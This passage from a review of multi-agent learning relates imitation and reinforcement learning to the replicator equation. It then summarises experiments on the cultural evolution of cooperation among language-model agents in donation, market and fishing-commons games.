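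Suppose 60 per cent of a large population always cooperates, the rest always defects, and agents are paired at random for a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperators average 1.8 points and defectors 3.4. With λ = 1, a cooperator that compares itself with a defector switches about 83 per cent of the time, while a defector that compares itself with a cooperator switches about 17 per cent. The two comparisons are equally common, so cooperation declines even though no agent has worked out that defecting scores higher.

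If selection is weak, the share of cooperators, x, changes at a rate proportional to

x(1 − x) × (cooperators' payoff − defectors' payoff).

This is the replicator equation for two strategies. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, proves that the equation describes random imitation in an infinitely large population when agents copy only those who earn more. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) derives a form of the equation from a different rule, in which the chance of copying an agent equals that agent's payoff.

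The replicator equation can also describe a single learner. In Cross learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, an agent stores a probability for each action. After receiving a reward r, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it raises the probability p of the action it took by αr(1 − p) and lowers the others in proportion. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) shows that two such learners follow the replicator equation as the learning rate α approaches zero. In that limit, a population in which 60 per cent cooperate changes in the same way as a learner that cooperates 60 per cent of the time.

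The comparison doesn't extend to every result about Q-learners. Cross learning stores no estimates of future reward, so it can't produce the effects of outdated or optimistic estimates. Copying can also be imperfect. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, users copied a model and an attitude but drew a new program of that type, so they might not play exactly like the user they copied.

### Cultural evolution among language agents

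In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied selection among strategies that language models wrote. Twelve copies of a model each wrote a strategy for a donation game and played 12 rounds. In each round, one member of each pair could give resources to the other, who received twice the amount given. No agent met the same partner twice, but donors could see how the recipient had recently treated someone else.

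After each generation, the six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and this continued for ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes compare a new generation to users replacing agents that do badly, or companies changing their models or prompts.

The experiment ran five times with each of three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet developed high cooperation in three runs. GPT-4o's resources fell slightly over the generations in all five runs, and Gemini 1.5 Flash improved in several runs before cooperation collapsed. Changing the donation multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3 did not change the broad pattern for any model.

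How much the first generation gave may have determined the outcome for Claude. In the three successful runs, agents initially gave 50 to 54 per cent of their resources, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two, but five runs are too few to establish a threshold for initial giving. Starting estimates can similarly determine whether a pair of Q-learners cooperates.

Selection may not have caused all of the change. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model may have rewritten any strategy it read in the direction of its existing bias.

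Pilgrim and colleagues later included a control for this problem, though in a market instead of a social dilemma. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different prompts solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. New agents replaced bankrupt ones, with prompts rewritten from those of the most profitable agents. The agents had no memory and never learned how the market paid them.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round |
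|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Charges for each token of output | 37% | 10% |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% |

Accuracy also rose under random replacement, though not significantly over ten runs, so rewriting itself may have favoured careful prompts. But accuracy ended significantly above that control in one market and significantly below it in the other, which is good evidence of selection. In the market that charged for output, surviving prompts told agents not to show their working, and the agents made more mistakes as a result. A population can evidently respond to incentives that its members don't know about, and selection for one trait can change another that isn't rewarded.

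Learning from successful peers doesn't necessarily protect a shared resource. Gupta and colleagues had groups of language agents play a fishing game. Some groups could see how their peers had fared, some could vote on a shared rule, some could do both, and some could do neither. The agents read their peers' results in the prompt and decided what to do, instead of copying by formula. Groups with neither option lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Those that could only learn from peers lasted 17.6, while those that could only vote lasted 27.1.

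Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents may imitate short-term winners, who in a commons can be the agents that take too much. Peer learning did better in some groups that started with altruistic norms. In Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk simulation, wider comparisons helped a more cooperative model spread when risk was high, so the effect of copying depends partly on whose success an agent can see.

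### Which learning effects have returned

| Timescale | Effects that could return | What experiments have found |
|---|---|---|
| One episode | Changes caused by the other players' adaptation; lasting effects of early moves | The history shown in a prompt changes cooperation and prices |
| Notes or prompts across episodes | Agents undermining each other's lessons; giving up exploration too soon | Both have occurred, and lessons can fail in new games |
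| Switching by users | Chance fluctuations; dependence on the starting mix; gradual spread of defection | Selfish strategies spread in simulated populations, and runs of the donation game diverged |
| Retraining | Nearly all effects of the update rule, including learning rates and exploration | Ordinary training led to greedy play, and opponent-aware training often prevented it |

The evidence at the third timescale comes from simulated users. Real users also choose based on price, speed and habit, and may never see what other people's agents earn. The differences between model generations described earlier don't provide the missing evidence about real users, since developers change many things between releases.

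Several results remain untested at the fourth timescale. Piche and colleagues used one learning rate and did not vary how much the models explored. Their agents also trained against current or past versions of themselves, so the experiments don't show whether two separately trained models would take turns exploiting each other, as some Q-learners do. To find out, researchers could train two models with separate weights on the same game and vary one model's learning rate at a time.

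How much this matters in practice depends on whether developers reward agents for their own results when dealing with other agents. Piche and colleagues say that developers currently train agents as if everyone else were a fixed part of the environment. Independent learners make the same assumption, which becomes false once several developers retrain their agents on interactions with one another's agents.
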